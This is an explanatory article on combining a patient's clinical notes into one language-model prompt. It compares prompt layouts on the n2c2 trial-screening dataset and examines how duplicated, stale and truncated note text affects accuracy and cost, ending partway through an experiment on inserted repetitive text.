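# Combining many clinical notes in one language-model prompt: how duplicated, contradictory and cut-off text causes errors

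## What a patient's record contains and why notes are joined in one prompt

A patient's record, also called the chart or electronic health record, is all the documents and data that a health system holds on one person. Laboratory values, prescriptions and billing codes are stored in tables. The rest is free text, and each free-text document is called a note, such as a doctor's account of a visit or a radiologist's report on a scan. Hospitals and researchers now ask questions about records using language models, which are programs trained on very large amounts of text to write replies to the text they receive. Because the answer may be in any of the notes, or spread across several, they often join many notes end to end (concatenation) and send them with the question as a single piece of text, the prompt.

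Researchers have studied this most closely for clinical trials, where someone must decide whether each patient qualifies. In *Zero-Shot Clinical Trial Patient Matching with LLMs*, Wornow, Lozano and colleagues (2024) say that over 80 percent of the relevant information is in free text. A research coordinator reads this text manually, and screening one patient for a late-stage cancer trial can take almost an hour.

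### The notes and the people who write them

A hospital stay usually opens with a "history and physical", in which the admitting doctor records the complaint, past illnesses, current medicines and examination findings. Progress notes follow, typically one or more a day, and tell the next doctor on duty how the patient is doing and what the plan is. Specialists whom the ward team calls in write consultation notes, radiologists report on scans, and staff going off shift leave handoff notes. At the end of the stay, a doctor writes a discharge summary for whoever looks after the patient next. Myers, Dligach and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Retrieval-Augmented Generation vs. Long-Context Input for Clinical Reasoning over EHRs*, counted an average of 110 notes per stay across 200 stays of a week or longer at a US hospital.

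Outpatient notes are more mixed. The sixty clinic letters in *Evaluation of a Concept Mapping Task Using Named Entity Recognition and Normalization*, dictated by specialists at a Cambridge hospital, averaged 385 words and consisted mostly of ordinary paragraphs. The notes in *Automated abstraction of clinical parameters of multiple myeloma from real-world clinical notes*, which covered patients with a blood cancer, had a median length of 977 words. Note titles are a poor guide to content. The 316 notes in *Developing a manually annotated clinical document corpus to identify phenotypic information* had 92 different titles, and nearly a third of the notes were short addenda or came from services such as nutrition and occupational therapy.

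Layout also carries meaning, which can be lost when text is joined. *Cohort Selection for Clinical Trials From Longitudinal Patient Records* (Spasic, Krzeminski and colleagues, 2019) describes a doctor's list with one item per line and no full stops. One line records a past cerebral infarction (a stroke) and the next a normal myocardial scan (a scan of the heart muscle). If the lines are joined, "infarction" appears next to "myocardial", and a program may find a heart attack the patient never had.

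No kind of note is complete, because each author writes for a purpose. In *An end-to-end hybrid algorithm for automated medication discrepancy detection*, annotators marked about 53 medication details per discharge summary, compared with three per overview note. Yet Myers and colleagues observe that doctors leave out of the summary what a colleague can infer. For example, a summary may record a kidney transplant and its complications without naming the kidney disease. Billing coders do the opposite and list minor matters such as an old smoking habit. The table of administered drugs lists every antibiotic dose but not which infection the doctor was treating. Even the date on a note can be wrong, since it may be the date of filing rather than writing.

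### Why one question can need several notes

Take an invented patient, a woman of 68, and the question of whether she takes aspirin. Four notes bear on it.

| Date | Note | What the author wrote |
|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | Cardiology clinic letter | MI last month. Start ASA 81 mg daily. |
| June 2023 | Discharge summary | Bleeding stomach ulcer. Hold ASA until clinic review. |
| September 2023 | Gastroenterology letter | Ulcer healed. May restart low-dose aspirin. |
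| January 2024 | Family doctor's progress note | Medication list: aspirin 81 mg daily. Says she never went back on it after the ulcer. |

"MI" is myocardial infarction, a heart attack, and "ASA" is aspirin. The cardiology letter alone suggests that the patient is taking aspirin, while the discharge summary alone suggests that she isn't. The gastroenterologist said she could take it, but that doesn't show whether she did. The last note has the correct answer, but it also includes a list that the record software filled in from older entries, and that list gives the wrong answer.

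If the question is instead whether she has ever taken aspirin to prevent a heart attack, the answer becomes yes. The evidence is in the cardiology letter, the only one of the four that gives a reason for the drug. n2c2's *2018 Challenge*, which announced a research competition on trial screening, uses nearly the same example to explain that a program that finds the word "aspirin" must also find out why the patient takes it. A simple word search also picks up allergy entries, where "aspirin" means that the patient should avoid it, and Spasic and colleagues had to filter these out.

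### Prompts, tokens and context windows

A language model can use only its prompt and the general knowledge it gained in training. If the prompt contains only the discharge summary, the model cannot know about the January visit. A researcher can send each note in a separate prompt, but must then merge four answers that disagree. If the notes are joined in one prompt, the model does the merging and can compare dates and reasons across all of them.

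A model's context window limits how much text can be joined in one prompt. The window is the largest number of tokens, or short pieces of text, that the model can take in at once, and the instructions, notes and question must all fit in it. In clinical English, a token is roughly three or four characters. A common word is often one token, while a drug name or a string of laboratory results may take many. BERT, a language model from 2018, takes 512 tokens, and the three models that Myers and colleagues tested in 2025 take 128,000. Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented LLMs for Evidence Localization in Clinical Trial Recruitment*, cite Gemini 3 as an example of models that accept more than a million. This growth has made full-context prompting practical, which means giving a model the whole record, or as much of it as fits, without choosing passages.

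### Eligibility criteria and the n2c2 dataset

An eligibility criterion is a condition that a patient must meet (inclusion) or must not meet (exclusion) to join a trial. A diabetes trial might include only people whose HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over the past few months, is between 6.5 and 9.5 percent. It might exclude anyone who has had a heart attack in the last six months. Overlooking the HbA1c result would keep a suitable patient out of the trial, while overlooking the heart attack would let an unsuitable one in.

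Much of the research on automatic screening uses one public dataset, released in 2018 by the organisers of the n2c2 (National NLP Clinical Challenges) competition. It holds the notes of 288 patients with diabetes from hospitals in Boston, 202 of them for building systems and 86 for testing. The organisers removed names and shifted dates. Each patient has two to five notes. As Spasic and colleagues describe, researchers receive these already joined in a single text file, in date order, with a line at the head of each note giving its date.

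Thirteen criteria apply to every patient. The table gives the time window for each criterion and the number of patients who meet it. The time windows come from the annotation guidelines that Spasic and colleagues reprint, and the patient counts come from Chen and colleagues.

| Label | Condition | Time window | Patients who meet it (of 288) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABDOMINAL | Abdominal surgery, bowel resection or small bowel obstruction | Any | 107 |
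| ADVANCED-CAD | Advanced coronary artery disease | Present | 170 |
| ALCOHOL-ABUSE | Drinks more than the weekly recommended limit | Present | 10 |
| ASP-FOR-MI | Aspirin to prevent a heart attack | Any | 230 |
| CREATININE | Serum creatinine (a kidney measure) above normal | Any | 106 |
| DIETSUPP-2MOS | Dietary supplement other than vitamin D | Past 2 months | 149 |
| DRUG-ABUSE | Drug abuse | Any | 15 |
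| ENGLISH | Speaks English | Any | 265 |
| HBA1C | HbA1c between 6.5 and 9.5 percent | Any | 102 |
| KETO-1YR | Ketoacidosis (a dangerous complication of diabetes) | Past year | 1 |
| MAJOR-DIABETES | Major complication of diabetes | Any | 156 |
| MAKES-DECISIONS | Makes own medical decisions | Present | 277 |
| MI-6MOS | Heart attack | Past 6 months | 26 |

A criterion that the notes don't mention counts as "not met", with two exceptions. Under the guidelines, patients are presumed to speak English and make their own decisions unless a note indicates otherwise. All thirteen criteria count as inclusion criteria, although a real trial would be more likely to use several of them, such as a recent heart attack, to exclude people. No trial recruited these patients, so the dataset tests whether a system can read notes, but it doesn't test the final enrolment decision.

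Two medical experts labelled every patient as "met" or "not met" on each criterion. Their average agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was a modest 0.54, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Their raw agreement was 84.9 percent, according to *n2c2 2018 track1*, the dataset's page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing data and models. The raw figure is much higher because nearly all patients have the same label on some criteria, which makes chance agreement common. For example, two people who each marked a random 96 percent of patients as making their own decisions would agree on more than 90 percent of them. Since the experts' agreement was only modest, a model that differs from the official label on this dataset is not always wrong.

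The files average 2,711 words per patient, though Wornow and colleagues' description of two to five notes "with an average of 2,711 words each" can be misread as giving the length of a single note. Tai and Tannier (2025), in *Clinical trial cohort selection using Large Language Models on n2c2 Challenges*, report 781,006 "tokens" in 1,267 notes, or 2,711 per patient and only about 616 per note. Their "tokens" appear to be words, an older usage of the term. Chen and colleagues also give 2,711 tokens per patient in describing the data, but when they counted tokens as a language model reads them, they found a mean of 5,290 per patient, ranging from 1,670 to 15,186. Clinical text therefore takes up about two tokens per word.

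Even the longest n2c2 file would fill only about an eighth of a 128,000-token window. The hospital stays Myers and colleagues collected averaged 74,000 tokens, so a good result on n2c2 is weak evidence that a model can handle real records.

### How researchers score the answers

Most studies of the dataset report an F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms. Precision is the share of patients marked "met" who really meet the criterion. Recall is the share of patients who really meet it that the system marks. F1 combines the two:

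F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The n2c2 organisers compute F1 separately for the "met" and "not met" answers, then take the plain average. Spasic and colleagues' system had a precision of 83.97 percent and a recall of 91.29 percent on "met", which gives an F1 of 87.47. Its F1 on "not met" was 90.61, so its overall score was 89.04, or 0.89 on the 0-to-1 scale that most papers use.

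That figure is a micro-F1, which pools the decisions on all criteria before calculating the score. Macro-F1 calculates a score for each of the thirteen criteria and averages them, so a rare condition counts as much as a common one. This sometimes makes macro-F1 erratic. For example, no patient in the test set had ketoacidosis in the past year. Spasic and colleagues found that their system and three competitors made no mistakes on that criterion, but all scored 50 percent on it because F1 for an empty "met" group counts as zero.

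Wornow and colleagues scored a baseline that ignored the notes and answered only from how common each answer is. It reached a micro-F1 of 0.76 and a macro-F1 of 0.43, so a system with a micro-F1 of 0.80 has learned rather little from the text.

### Questioning a whole record in the hospital

Clinicians already work this way outside the research datasets. Stanford's hospitals built ChatEHR, a tool inside the record software that loads a patient's record into a model's context window. Stanford Medicine's *Clinicians can 'chat' with medical records through new AI software, ChatEHR* (2025) says typical questions include whether the patient has allergies or has had a colonoscopy, and stresses that the tool gathers information and does not give medical advice. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) counts 1,075 trained users and 23,000 sessions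 in about three months. Penn Medicine is testing a similar assistant, Chart Hero, which links every statement in its replies to the source in the chart, according to *New AI tool helps doctors to sift and synthesize patient data* (Otto, 2026). Penn Medicine's *Chart Hero* page (2026) lists trial screening among the uses under study. Commercial versions have followed. In September 2026, ASCO AI in Oncology's *New EHR Connection Allows Clinicians to Query Patient Charts Through ChatGPT* (2026) reported that clinicians could reach patient records from within ChatGPT for Healthcare. The link to Epic, a widely used record system, is read-only, according to OpenAI's *Using the Epic plugin with ChatGPT and Codex*.

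Shah and colleagues estimated that 719 ChatEHR summaries contained an average of 0.73 statements with no support in the record and 1.60 that contradicted it. Most of the errors they checked by hand during the pilot concerned the order of events, confused numbers, who had done what, or the overall plan of care. They did not trace the errors to particular features of the notes, so the share that comes from joining many notes is unknown.

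Joined notes are known to cause trouble in four ways. First, the same passage may reach the model many times, because clinicians paste text from earlier notes into new ones (copy-forward) and templates and automatic imports add more repetition. This duplication is a large part of what doctors call note bloat. Second, notes contradict one another, sometimes because an author made a mistake and often because a statement that was once true stays in the record after the facts have changed (a stale entry). Third, when the joined text exceeds the context window or a limit the researcher has set, some of it must be cut, and this truncation can remove the only note that contains the answer. Fourth, a model may use a long input poorly even when all of it fits. The best-known example is "lost in the middle", the tendency to use facts in the middle of a long text less reliably than facts near its beginning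 or end.

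## Four ways to put notes and criteria into prompts, and how they compare

The harm these problems do depends partly on how the researcher builds the prompt. The researcher can give a model the same notes and criteria as one long text followed by thirteen questions, or as dozens of short texts with one question each. Wornow and colleagues compared four such layouts on the n2c2 dataset and found that they differed in accuracy and cost.

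### Building a prompt step by step

The researcher first chooses an order for the notes. Date order, which the n2c2 files use, lets the model follow events as they happened. For the invented aspirin patient, "start" comes first, then "hold", then "may restart". The order also determines which notes fall in the middle of a long text and which ones truncation removes.

Each note then needs a header with its date and type. The top of the prompt for the aspirin patient might look like this:

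```
Current date: January 2024

Note 1 of 4 | March 2022 | Cardiology clinic letter
MI last month. Start ASA 81 mg daily.

Note 2 of 4 | June 2023 | Discharge summary
Bleeding stomach ulcer. Hold ASA until clinic review.
```

Without the dates, a model could count "MI last month" back from January 2024, put the heart attack in December 2023, and mark the patient as meeting MI-6MOS, when the heart attack was 23 months ago. Without the note types, nothing shows that "may restart low-dose aspirin" was a specialist's advice to another doctor. Without boundaries between notes, the last line of one runs into the first line of the next, as in the list where "infarction" ended up beside "myocardial".

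A time window such as "the past six months" also needs an end point. Wornow and colleagues set the "current date" to the date of the patient's last note. *Real-world validation of a multimodal LLM-powered pipeline* (Callies, Bodinier and colleagues, 2025) describes a screening tool built at the company Inato. Its prompt also gives a current date and includes an instruction to take particular care with it when a criterion mentions a period. The template that Chen and colleagues print has no date line, so the model has to work out the end point from the notes.

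This may matter more when the model sees only excerpts. Chen and colleagues gave MedGemma, Google's medical language model, either the full record or ten retrieved passages. Its F1 on MI-6MOS was 0.88 with the full record and 0.72 with the passages. A passage cut from the middle of a note may lack the date at the note's head, which could explain the drop, but Chen and colleagues did not test this. The score for dietary supplements in the past two months was higher with the passages, at 0.80 compared with 0.76. Morrison, Sushil and Young (2025), in *A systematic review of trial-matching pipelines using large language models*, also warn that retrieval can lose the order of events.

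The wording of the criteria mattered more than the layout. The n2c2 dataset defines each criterion only briefly. Wornow and colleagues studied a few training patients who met each criterion and a few who did not, then rewrote the definitions. For example, the new definition of a dietary supplement says that a multivitamin or calcium carbonate always counts. The rewriting raised GPT-4's micro-F1 from 0.85 to 0.93 and GPT-3.5's from 0.69 to 0.82, while the largest gap between layouts was 0.03 for GPT-4 and 0.05 for GPT-3.5.

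Callies and colleagues chose not to rewrite criteria, because trial sponsors word them carefully and a change could have unintended effects. However, in *AI-Driven Patient Screening for Clinical Trials in Pancreatic Cancer*, which tested three models on 85 patients, the models disagreed with human reviewers more often on longer criteria.

Some researchers also add worked examples. When Wornow and colleagues added one, their prompts became about two and a half times as long, and GPT-4 generally did slightly worse. But Tai and Tannier tested smaller open models on the same dataset and found that several examples, which they revised after looking at earlier results, consistently worked better than a plain prompt.

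The last step is to ask for the answer in a fixed form that a program can read. For every criterion, Wornow and colleagues asked for its name, a list of the patient's medicines and supplements, a rationale, a verdict and a level of confidence. The verdict could only be true or false, and false meant either "does not meet" or "impossible to tell". That suits n2c2, where a condition the notes don't mention usually counts as "not met". In ordinary use, missing information needs its own answer. Callies and colleagues' tool can answer "insufficient information", and 1,999 of the 7,021 decisions they collected from research sites had the label "unknown".

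### The four layouts and what they cost

Wornow and colleagues tested the model with all the criteria in one call and with one criterion per call, where a call is one prompt and the model's reply. In each case, they gave it the patient's notes either merged together or one at a time.

In the table, N is the number of notes, C is the number of criteria and T is the total number of tokens in the notes. The number of tokens is p for the fixed instructions, d for each criterion's definition and a for the answer for each criterion. The worked example assumes 4 notes of 1,300 tokens each, 13 criteria, 400 tokens of instructions, 50 tokens per definition and 80 per answer.

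| Layout | Calls | Tokens | Calls in the example | Tokens in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All criteria, merged notes | 1 | T + p + C(d + a) | 1 | 7,290 |
| All criteria, single notes | N | T + N(p + C(d + a)) | 4 | 13,560 |
| One criterion, merged notes | C | C(T + p + d + a) | 13 | 74,490 |
| One criterion, single notes | N × C | C × T + N × C(p + d + a) | 52 | 95,160 |

Most of the difference comes from how many times the model reads the notes. Both one-criterion layouts send every note thirteen times. Sending notes one at a time adds less, because the instructions and definitions are repeated with each note and the model writes a new set of answers each time. The assumed sizes are close to those in the experiment, where GPT-4 used about 8,000, 15,300, 76,900 and 103,800 tokens per patient, in the order of the table.

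In the real records that Myers and colleagues studied, hospital stays averaged 110 notes and 74,000 tokens. On the same assumptions, putting all notes and all criteria in one prompt would take one call and about 76,000 tokens. Giving each note its own prompt with all the criteria would take 110 calls and about 304,000 tokens, and using a separate prompt for each note and criterion pair would take 1,430 calls and 1.7 million tokens.

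### What the experiment found

Wornow and colleagues ran the four layouts on the 86 n2c2 test patients, who have 377 notes in total. They used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 without any training on the task. Costs are for the whole test set at January 2024 prices.

| Model | Layout | Precision | Recall | Macro-F1 | Micro-F1 | Calls | Tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | All criteria, merged notes | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.77 | 86 | 0.64M | $1.24 |
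| GPT-3.5 | All criteria, single notes | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.80 | 377 | 1.31M | $2.41 |
| GPT-3.5 | One criterion, merged notes | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.82 | 1,118 | 6.66M | $13.19 |
| GPT-3.5 | One criterion, single notes | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 4,901 | 9.04M | $17.61 |
| GPT-4 | All criteria, merged notes | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 86 | 0.69M | $74.77 |
| GPT-4 | All criteria, single notes | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.93 | 377 | 1.32M | $133.08 |
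| GPT-4 | One criterion, merged notes | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.92 | 1,118 | 6.61M | $780.99 |
| GPT-4 | One criterion, single notes | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.92 | 4,901 | 8.93M | $1,021.65 |

Merging all the notes and asking about all the criteria gave the lowest scores with both models. GPT-3.5 scored 0.77 this way, barely above the 0.76 of a baseline that did not use the notes. GPT-4's scores correspond to roughly 110 wrong decisions out of 1,118 with this layout, compared with 80 to 90 with each of the others. The records fit in the models' context windows, so truncation was not the cause.

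Wornow and colleagues preferred prompts that combined all the criteria with a single note. With GPT-4, this method had the best micro-F1 and cost about $1.55 per patient. That was a sixth of the cost of checking one criterion at a time against merged notes, but nearly twice the cost of combining all the criteria with merged notes.

GPT-4's scores fell when it answered all thirteen criteria from the merged notes in one reply. Neither the merging nor the number of questions explains the loss by itself. When GPT-4 read the same merged notes but answered one criterion at a time, its micro-F1 was 0.92 and its macro-F1 was 0.85, the best macro-F1 of the four layouts. When it answered all thirteen criteria about one note, its micro-F1 was 0.93. Combining merged notes with all thirteen criteria requires a single reply to include thirteen rationales and thirteen medication lists drawn from several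 notes, so the model may skip details, but Wornow and colleagues did not test that explanation.

Other research suggests that thirteen questions are not too many for a strong model. *A strategy for cost-effective large language model use at health system-scale* (2024) found that two models could handle up to 50 tasks in one prompt, for as little as a seventeenth of the cost. *A cost-effective LLM use in hospitals* (Becker's Hospital Review) names the two, of ten tested, as Llama-3-70b and GPT-4-turbo-128k, and reports that performance fell beyond 50 tasks.

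The differences between layouts are small enough that minor changes to the prompt can erase them. When Wornow and colleagues removed the rationale from the answer, GPT-4's micro-F1 rose by 0.01 with everything merged and fell by 0.01 or 0.02 in the other layouts, which put all four at about 0.91. When they added one worked example instead, the scores ranged from 0.88 with everything merged to 0.92 for one criterion with single notes, and the other two layouts both scored 0.90. GPT-3.5 was more consistent, and merging everything was still its worst layout without the rationale, at 0.80 compared with 0.82 to 0.85 for the others.

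The macro-F1 of 0.85 also needs caution, since macro-F1 can depend on very few patients. Only three test patients did not make their own medical decisions, and GPT-4 got all three wrong when it read single notes and answered all criteria. Getting one of them right would have raised that layout's macro-F1 by about 0.02, half the gap between its score and 0.85.

### Combining the verdicts on single notes

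With single notes, the model returns a separate verdict for each note, and a program must turn them into one verdict for the patient. Wornow and colleagues used three rules:

- For nine criteria, the patient meets the criterion if the model returns "met" for at least one note.
- For ENGLISH, the patient meets the criterion only if the model returns "met" for every note.
- For DIETSUPP-2MOS, MI-6MOS and KETO-1YR, the verdict on the most recent note within the time window decides.

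The any-note rule reduces missed evidence. Suppose a past operation appears in two notes and the model overlooks it 20 percent of the time in each. If the errors are independent, the rule misses the operation only 4 percent of the time. But false alarms accumulate with each added note. If the model wrongly returns "met" for 1 percent of notes, the chance of a wrong verdict is about 4 percent for a patient with 4 notes and 67 percent for a patient with 110. Errors in real notes are not independent, because copied passages can mislead the model in the same way each time, so the true chance of a false alarm would probably be lower. Even so, a rule that works for two to five notes may fail on a full hospital record.

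GPT-4's errors when each prompt held all criteria and a single note fit this pattern. The per-criterion scores imply 81 errors, of which 44 were a wrong "met" and 37 a wrong "not met". Forty of the 44 were on the nine criteria under the any-note rule. When a patient did not meet one of those nine criteria, GPT-4 wrongly answered "met" about 9 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent for the other four criteria. Part of that gap may be because the other four were easier. The aspirin criterion had the most wrong "met" answers, which GPT-4 gave for 11 of the 18 patients who did not meet it.

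The clearest contrast is between the ENGLISH and MAKES-DECISIONS criteria. The prompt kept the guidelines' presumption that patients speak English and make their own decisions, so a note that mentions neither produces "met" for both. A patient meets ENGLISH only if every note produces "met", so one note about an interpreter is enough to change the verdict. GPT-4 correctly identified 12 of the 13 patients who did not speak English. For MAKES-DECISIONS, a single "met" from any note is enough, so one unrelated note can outweigh another that describes severe dementia. GPT-4 missed all three patients who could not make their own decisions. The any-note rule would produce this error, but Wornow and colleagues did not examine the cause, and three patients are very few.

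Two other criteria under the any-note rule, ALCOHOL-ABUSE and ADVANCED-CAD, also concern the patient's present state. A patient who has stopped drinking heavily can therefore still meet the alcohol criterion because of an old note. Similarly, the any-note rule correctly answers whether the aspirin patient has ever taken aspirin to prevent a heart attack, but the 2022 letter makes it give the wrong answer about whether she takes it now.

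Under the most-recent-note rule, if the latest note is a short addendum that doesn't mention supplements, the model returns "not met" and the program ignores a supplement list from the week before. GPT-4 missed 5 of the 44 patients who took supplements and 2 of the 8 with a recent heart attack, though the published scores don't show how many of these errors came from the rule.

No rule for combining per-note answers can recover evidence that makes sense only when notes are read together. ADVANCED-CAD requires two of four signs of heart disease. If one note records an old heart attack and another records current angina (chest pain from poor blood flow to the heart), each note alone produces "not met", and so does combining the two answers. A model that reads the merged notes can count both signs. Missing such evidence seems to have been a minor problem on n2c2, where GPT-4 missed only 4 of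 the 45 patients with advanced disease.

*Universal Abstraction* (2025) describes a method between merging the notes and prompting with one note at a time. For each question, GPT-4 extracts the relevant facts from every note and summarizes them in date order, and the question is then answered from that summary. This removes duplicated and irrelevant text, keeps the dates, and has the model, rather than a fixed rule, combine the facts. But it needs many calls. With 4 notes and 13 criteria, separate extractions would take 52 calls and the final answers another 13. The final answer also can't use any fact that GPT-4 leaves out of the summary.

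### Evidence from newer models

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 have long been superseded, and no one appears to have repeated the four-way comparison on models from 2025 or 2026. Morrison and colleagues reviewed 31 studies of trial matching and found that differences in data and scoring limited how well the studies could be compared. Most later studies have chosen one layout and tested other things.

Callies and colleagues asked about one criterion per prompt and supplied the patient's merged notes as page images. OpenAI's o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, got 93 percent of 2,366 n2c2 decisions right using the dataset's original brief definitions. GPT-4 had reached a micro-F1 of only 0.85 with those definitions. The comparison is loose because 2,366 decisions correspond to 182 patients, not the 86 in the test set. Using o1 cost $0.15 per criterion, or about $1.95 per patient, compared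 with about $9 for GPT-4 in the same layout. Cost is therefore a weaker objection to asking about one criterion at a time than it was.

Chen and colleagues also gave their models merged notes and one criterion at a time. After training on n2c2 patients, MedGemma reached a micro-F1 of 0.885, Llama 3.1 reached 0.867 and GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, reached 0.791. All three scored below GPT-4's 0.92 in this layout, but they were smaller and had different instructions.

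Two studies of single notes used more recent or stronger models, but neither combined verdicts across a record. In *Note-Level Phenotyping of Multiple-Sclerosis Notes by a Large Language Model*, GPT-5.2 read 100 notes separately and assessed all the features of the disease at once, with a supporting excerpt for each. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* asked models ten yes-or-no questions about lung disease in separate prompts. The best two, gpt-oss-120b and o1, were right 97.5 and 97.3 percent of the time, compared with an average of 96.2 percent for three physicians. These scores show that strong models can read one clinic note about as well as a specialist, but it remains untested whether they lose accuracy when they read many notes and answer many questions in one call.

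## Duplicated text in the record: how much there is, what it does and how it is removed

Clinical notes repeat text from earlier notes, so a prompt that combines a patient's notes contains duplicated text. Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia (2022), in *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record*, examined all of the roughly 104 million notes written about almost two million adult patients in the Penn Medicine health system from 2015 to 2020. Half of the 33 billion words repeated text already in the same patient's record.

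### How repeated text gets into notes

Copy-forward, templates and automatic import all add text to a note without the doctor typing it. With copy-forward, a doctor can start from yesterday's note and edit only what has changed. A template supplies ready-made wording, such as the headings of a physical examination with normal findings already entered. Automatic import fills a placeholder with data from the record's tables, such as the latest blood results or the current medication list. Templates usually contain the placeholders, so most researchers count templated and imported text together.

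Epic's record software logs where each character in a note came from, so researchers can measure how much clinicians type. *Clinical Note Bloat Reduction for Efficient LLM Use* (Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2017 analysis by Wang, Khanna and Najafi of 23,630 inpatient progress notes. *The Growing Use of Copy-Paste and Its Impact* (Grattan, Florig and colleagues, 2026) reports the same kind of analysis for 60,127 progress notes written between 2017 and 2022 in an intensive care unit at a university in Oregon. *Length and Redundancy of Outpatient Progress Notes Across a Decade* (Rule, Bedrick and colleagues, 2021) covers clinic notes from the same university.

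| Notes | Typed or dictated | Copied | Templated or imported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inpatient progress notes (Wang, Khanna and Najafi) | 18% | 46% | 36% |
| Intensive care, doctors in training (Grattan and colleagues) | 16% | 50% | 34% |
| Intensive care, senior doctors (Grattan and colleagues) | 26% | 17% | 57% |
| Outpatient progress notes, 2018 (Rule and colleagues) | 29% | 15% | 56% |

The split between copied and imported text is less exact than the table suggests. *How original characterizing the source of text in progress notes*, an earlier conference abstract on the same 23,630 notes, reported 50 percent copied and 33 percent imported. Its figure for text that note authors entered themselves was the same, at 18 percent.

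Doctors in training do most of the copying. In the Oregon intensive care unit, the copied share of their notes rose from 42 percent in 2017 to 56 percent in 2022, while the typed share fell from 18 to 9 percent. Clinic notes rely more on templates. The difference matters when removing repetition, because copied text recurs within one patient's record, while template text recurs across thousands of patients.

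Repetition also explains most of the growth in note length. Rule and colleagues found that, across 2.7 million outpatient notes, median length rose from 401 words in 2009 to 642 in 2018. For about a million of those notes, they could also measure redundancy, the share of words that appear in the same order in the same author's previous note about the patient. Median redundancy rose from 47.9 to 58.8 percent. These medians imply roughly 210 new words per note in 2009 and 265 in 2018, so only about 55 of the 241 added words were new.

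Estimates of duplication depend on how it is defined. Steinkamp and colleagues counted a word as duplicated if it belonged to any run of ten words that had already appeared in the patient's record, whoever wrote it. They found that 46 percent of the duplicated text came from a different author, which a comparison with the author's own last note would miss. The duplicated share was lower in short records and approached 60 percent in those with the most notes. *Detecting clinically relevant new information in clinical notes across specialties and settings* reports redundancy of 68.3 percent for inpatient notes and 60.7 percent for outpatient notes, with specialties ranging from 25.5 percent in inpatient radiology to 76.3 percent in outpatient paediatrics. Because the ten-word method relies on exact matching, it misses paraphrase and probably underestimates the amount of repeated information.

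Clinicians copy text because record systems require a new document for each visit or hospital day, and few colleagues have time to read the old ones, so pasting a fact into the latest note keeps it visible. Steinkamp and colleagues call this a rational response to a badly designed system. They warn that banning copying would scatter facts over more notes, as already happens with telephone notes, which add an average of only 42 new words each. Grattan and colleagues note that bans have not lasted. People who build prompts from records will therefore keep receiving text that is half repetition.

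### Four possible harms

Repeated text costs money each time a model reads it. Cahoon and colleagues removed templated and copied text from the complete records of 1,000 randomly chosen Stanford patients, which cut an average of 220,167 tokens per patient. At the September 2026 list prices they used, reading a record once would cost $2.20 less with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and $0.17 less with Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. A researcher who sends the merged notes once for each of thirteen criteria would save thirteen times as much, unless the provider discounts text it has already processed.

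Repeated text can also take up space that other notes need. The Stanford figures work out to about 466,000 tokens per patient before trimming and 246,000 after. The average record would overflow a 128,000-token window either way, but trimming would let nearly twice as much of the history in. It is less clear whether that improves answers. Cahoon and colleagues trained classifiers to predict severe bleeding after childbirth and readmission to hospital from the most recent 32,000 tokens of notes. Trimming let the notes reach further back in time within that limit, but it barely changed how well the classifiers ranked patients by risk. The differences were all below 0.005 in AUROC, a measure on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

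A model might also mistake repetition for confirmation. If fifteen notes mention heart failure, fifteen doctors may have assessed it, or one doctor may have suspected it and others may have pasted the sentence into the other fourteen notes. The cardiology review *Artificial intelligence* points out that repeated mentions may indicate that a finding is important, and names redundancy as something model builders need to consider. To test the effect of repetition, researchers could hold the facts constant, vary the number of copies of one doubtful statement, and count how often a language model accepts it. None of the work described in this section does this.

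Copying also puts old text under a new date, so earlier findings can look current. Grattan and colleagues checked the copied passages in 173 intensive care notes against orders, results and the log of administered drugs, and found errors in 149 of them, including 58 statements that were no longer true. The physical examination contained copied text in three quarters of the notes, and in 18 notes it came entirely from another author. Templates can also insert default examination findings that nobody observed.

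Researchers have measured the number of wasted tokens well, and the amount of old text under new dates fairly well in one intensive care unit. They know much less about how repetition affects a model's answers.

### Adding repeated text to see what happens

The most direct evidence comes from Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026), in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, who added repetitive text to real records and measured how a model's output changed. They used 300 admissions from MIMIC-III, a public set of anonymised records from a Boston hospital's intensive care units. Each model received all the notes from before the discharge summary, in date order, and had to write the summary's account of the hospital stay. The researchers compared this account with the one the patient's clinician had written.

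The researchers inserted text in seven amounts, from 5 to 50 percent of the final record. To reach an inserted share d, a record of W words needs dW/(1 − d) added words. A 9,000-word record therefore needs 3,000 added words to reach 25 percent and 9,000 to reach 50 percent. They split the inserted text into notes of about 200 words and placed them at random points between the existing notes.

The inserted notes were of four kinds:

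- Copied problem lists, assessments and plans from earlier notes by human authors.
- Random paragraphs copied from earlier notes.
- Template wording and safety phrases with no facts about the patient.
- A summary of the notes up to that point, written by Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model from Alibaba.

The positions were the same for all four, and the copied and template notes were as long as the model's summaries. Any difference in the results therefore came from the content of the added text, not its length.

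When records contained added copied and template text, the main model tested, Google's Gemma-4-26B-A4B, wrote summaries about as good as those it wrote from the original records. The researchers measured overlap with the clinician's text using ROUGE-L, a score from 0 to 100 based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. Subtracting one published comparison from another suggests that copied problem lists lowered ROUGE-L by only about 0.1 of a point, even when they made up half the record.

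Model-written summary notes did lower the scores, and more so as their share of the record grew. Scores fell for all seven readers, which came from four model families. When the added notes made up a quarter of the record, ROUGE-L was 0.66 to 1.13 points lower than with copied problem lists of the same length. Summary notes from a second model, Nvidia's Nemotron-3.5-Lightning, lowered ROUGE-L by 0.57 points for the main reader. Qwen3.8-27B did no better with its own summaries than other models did.

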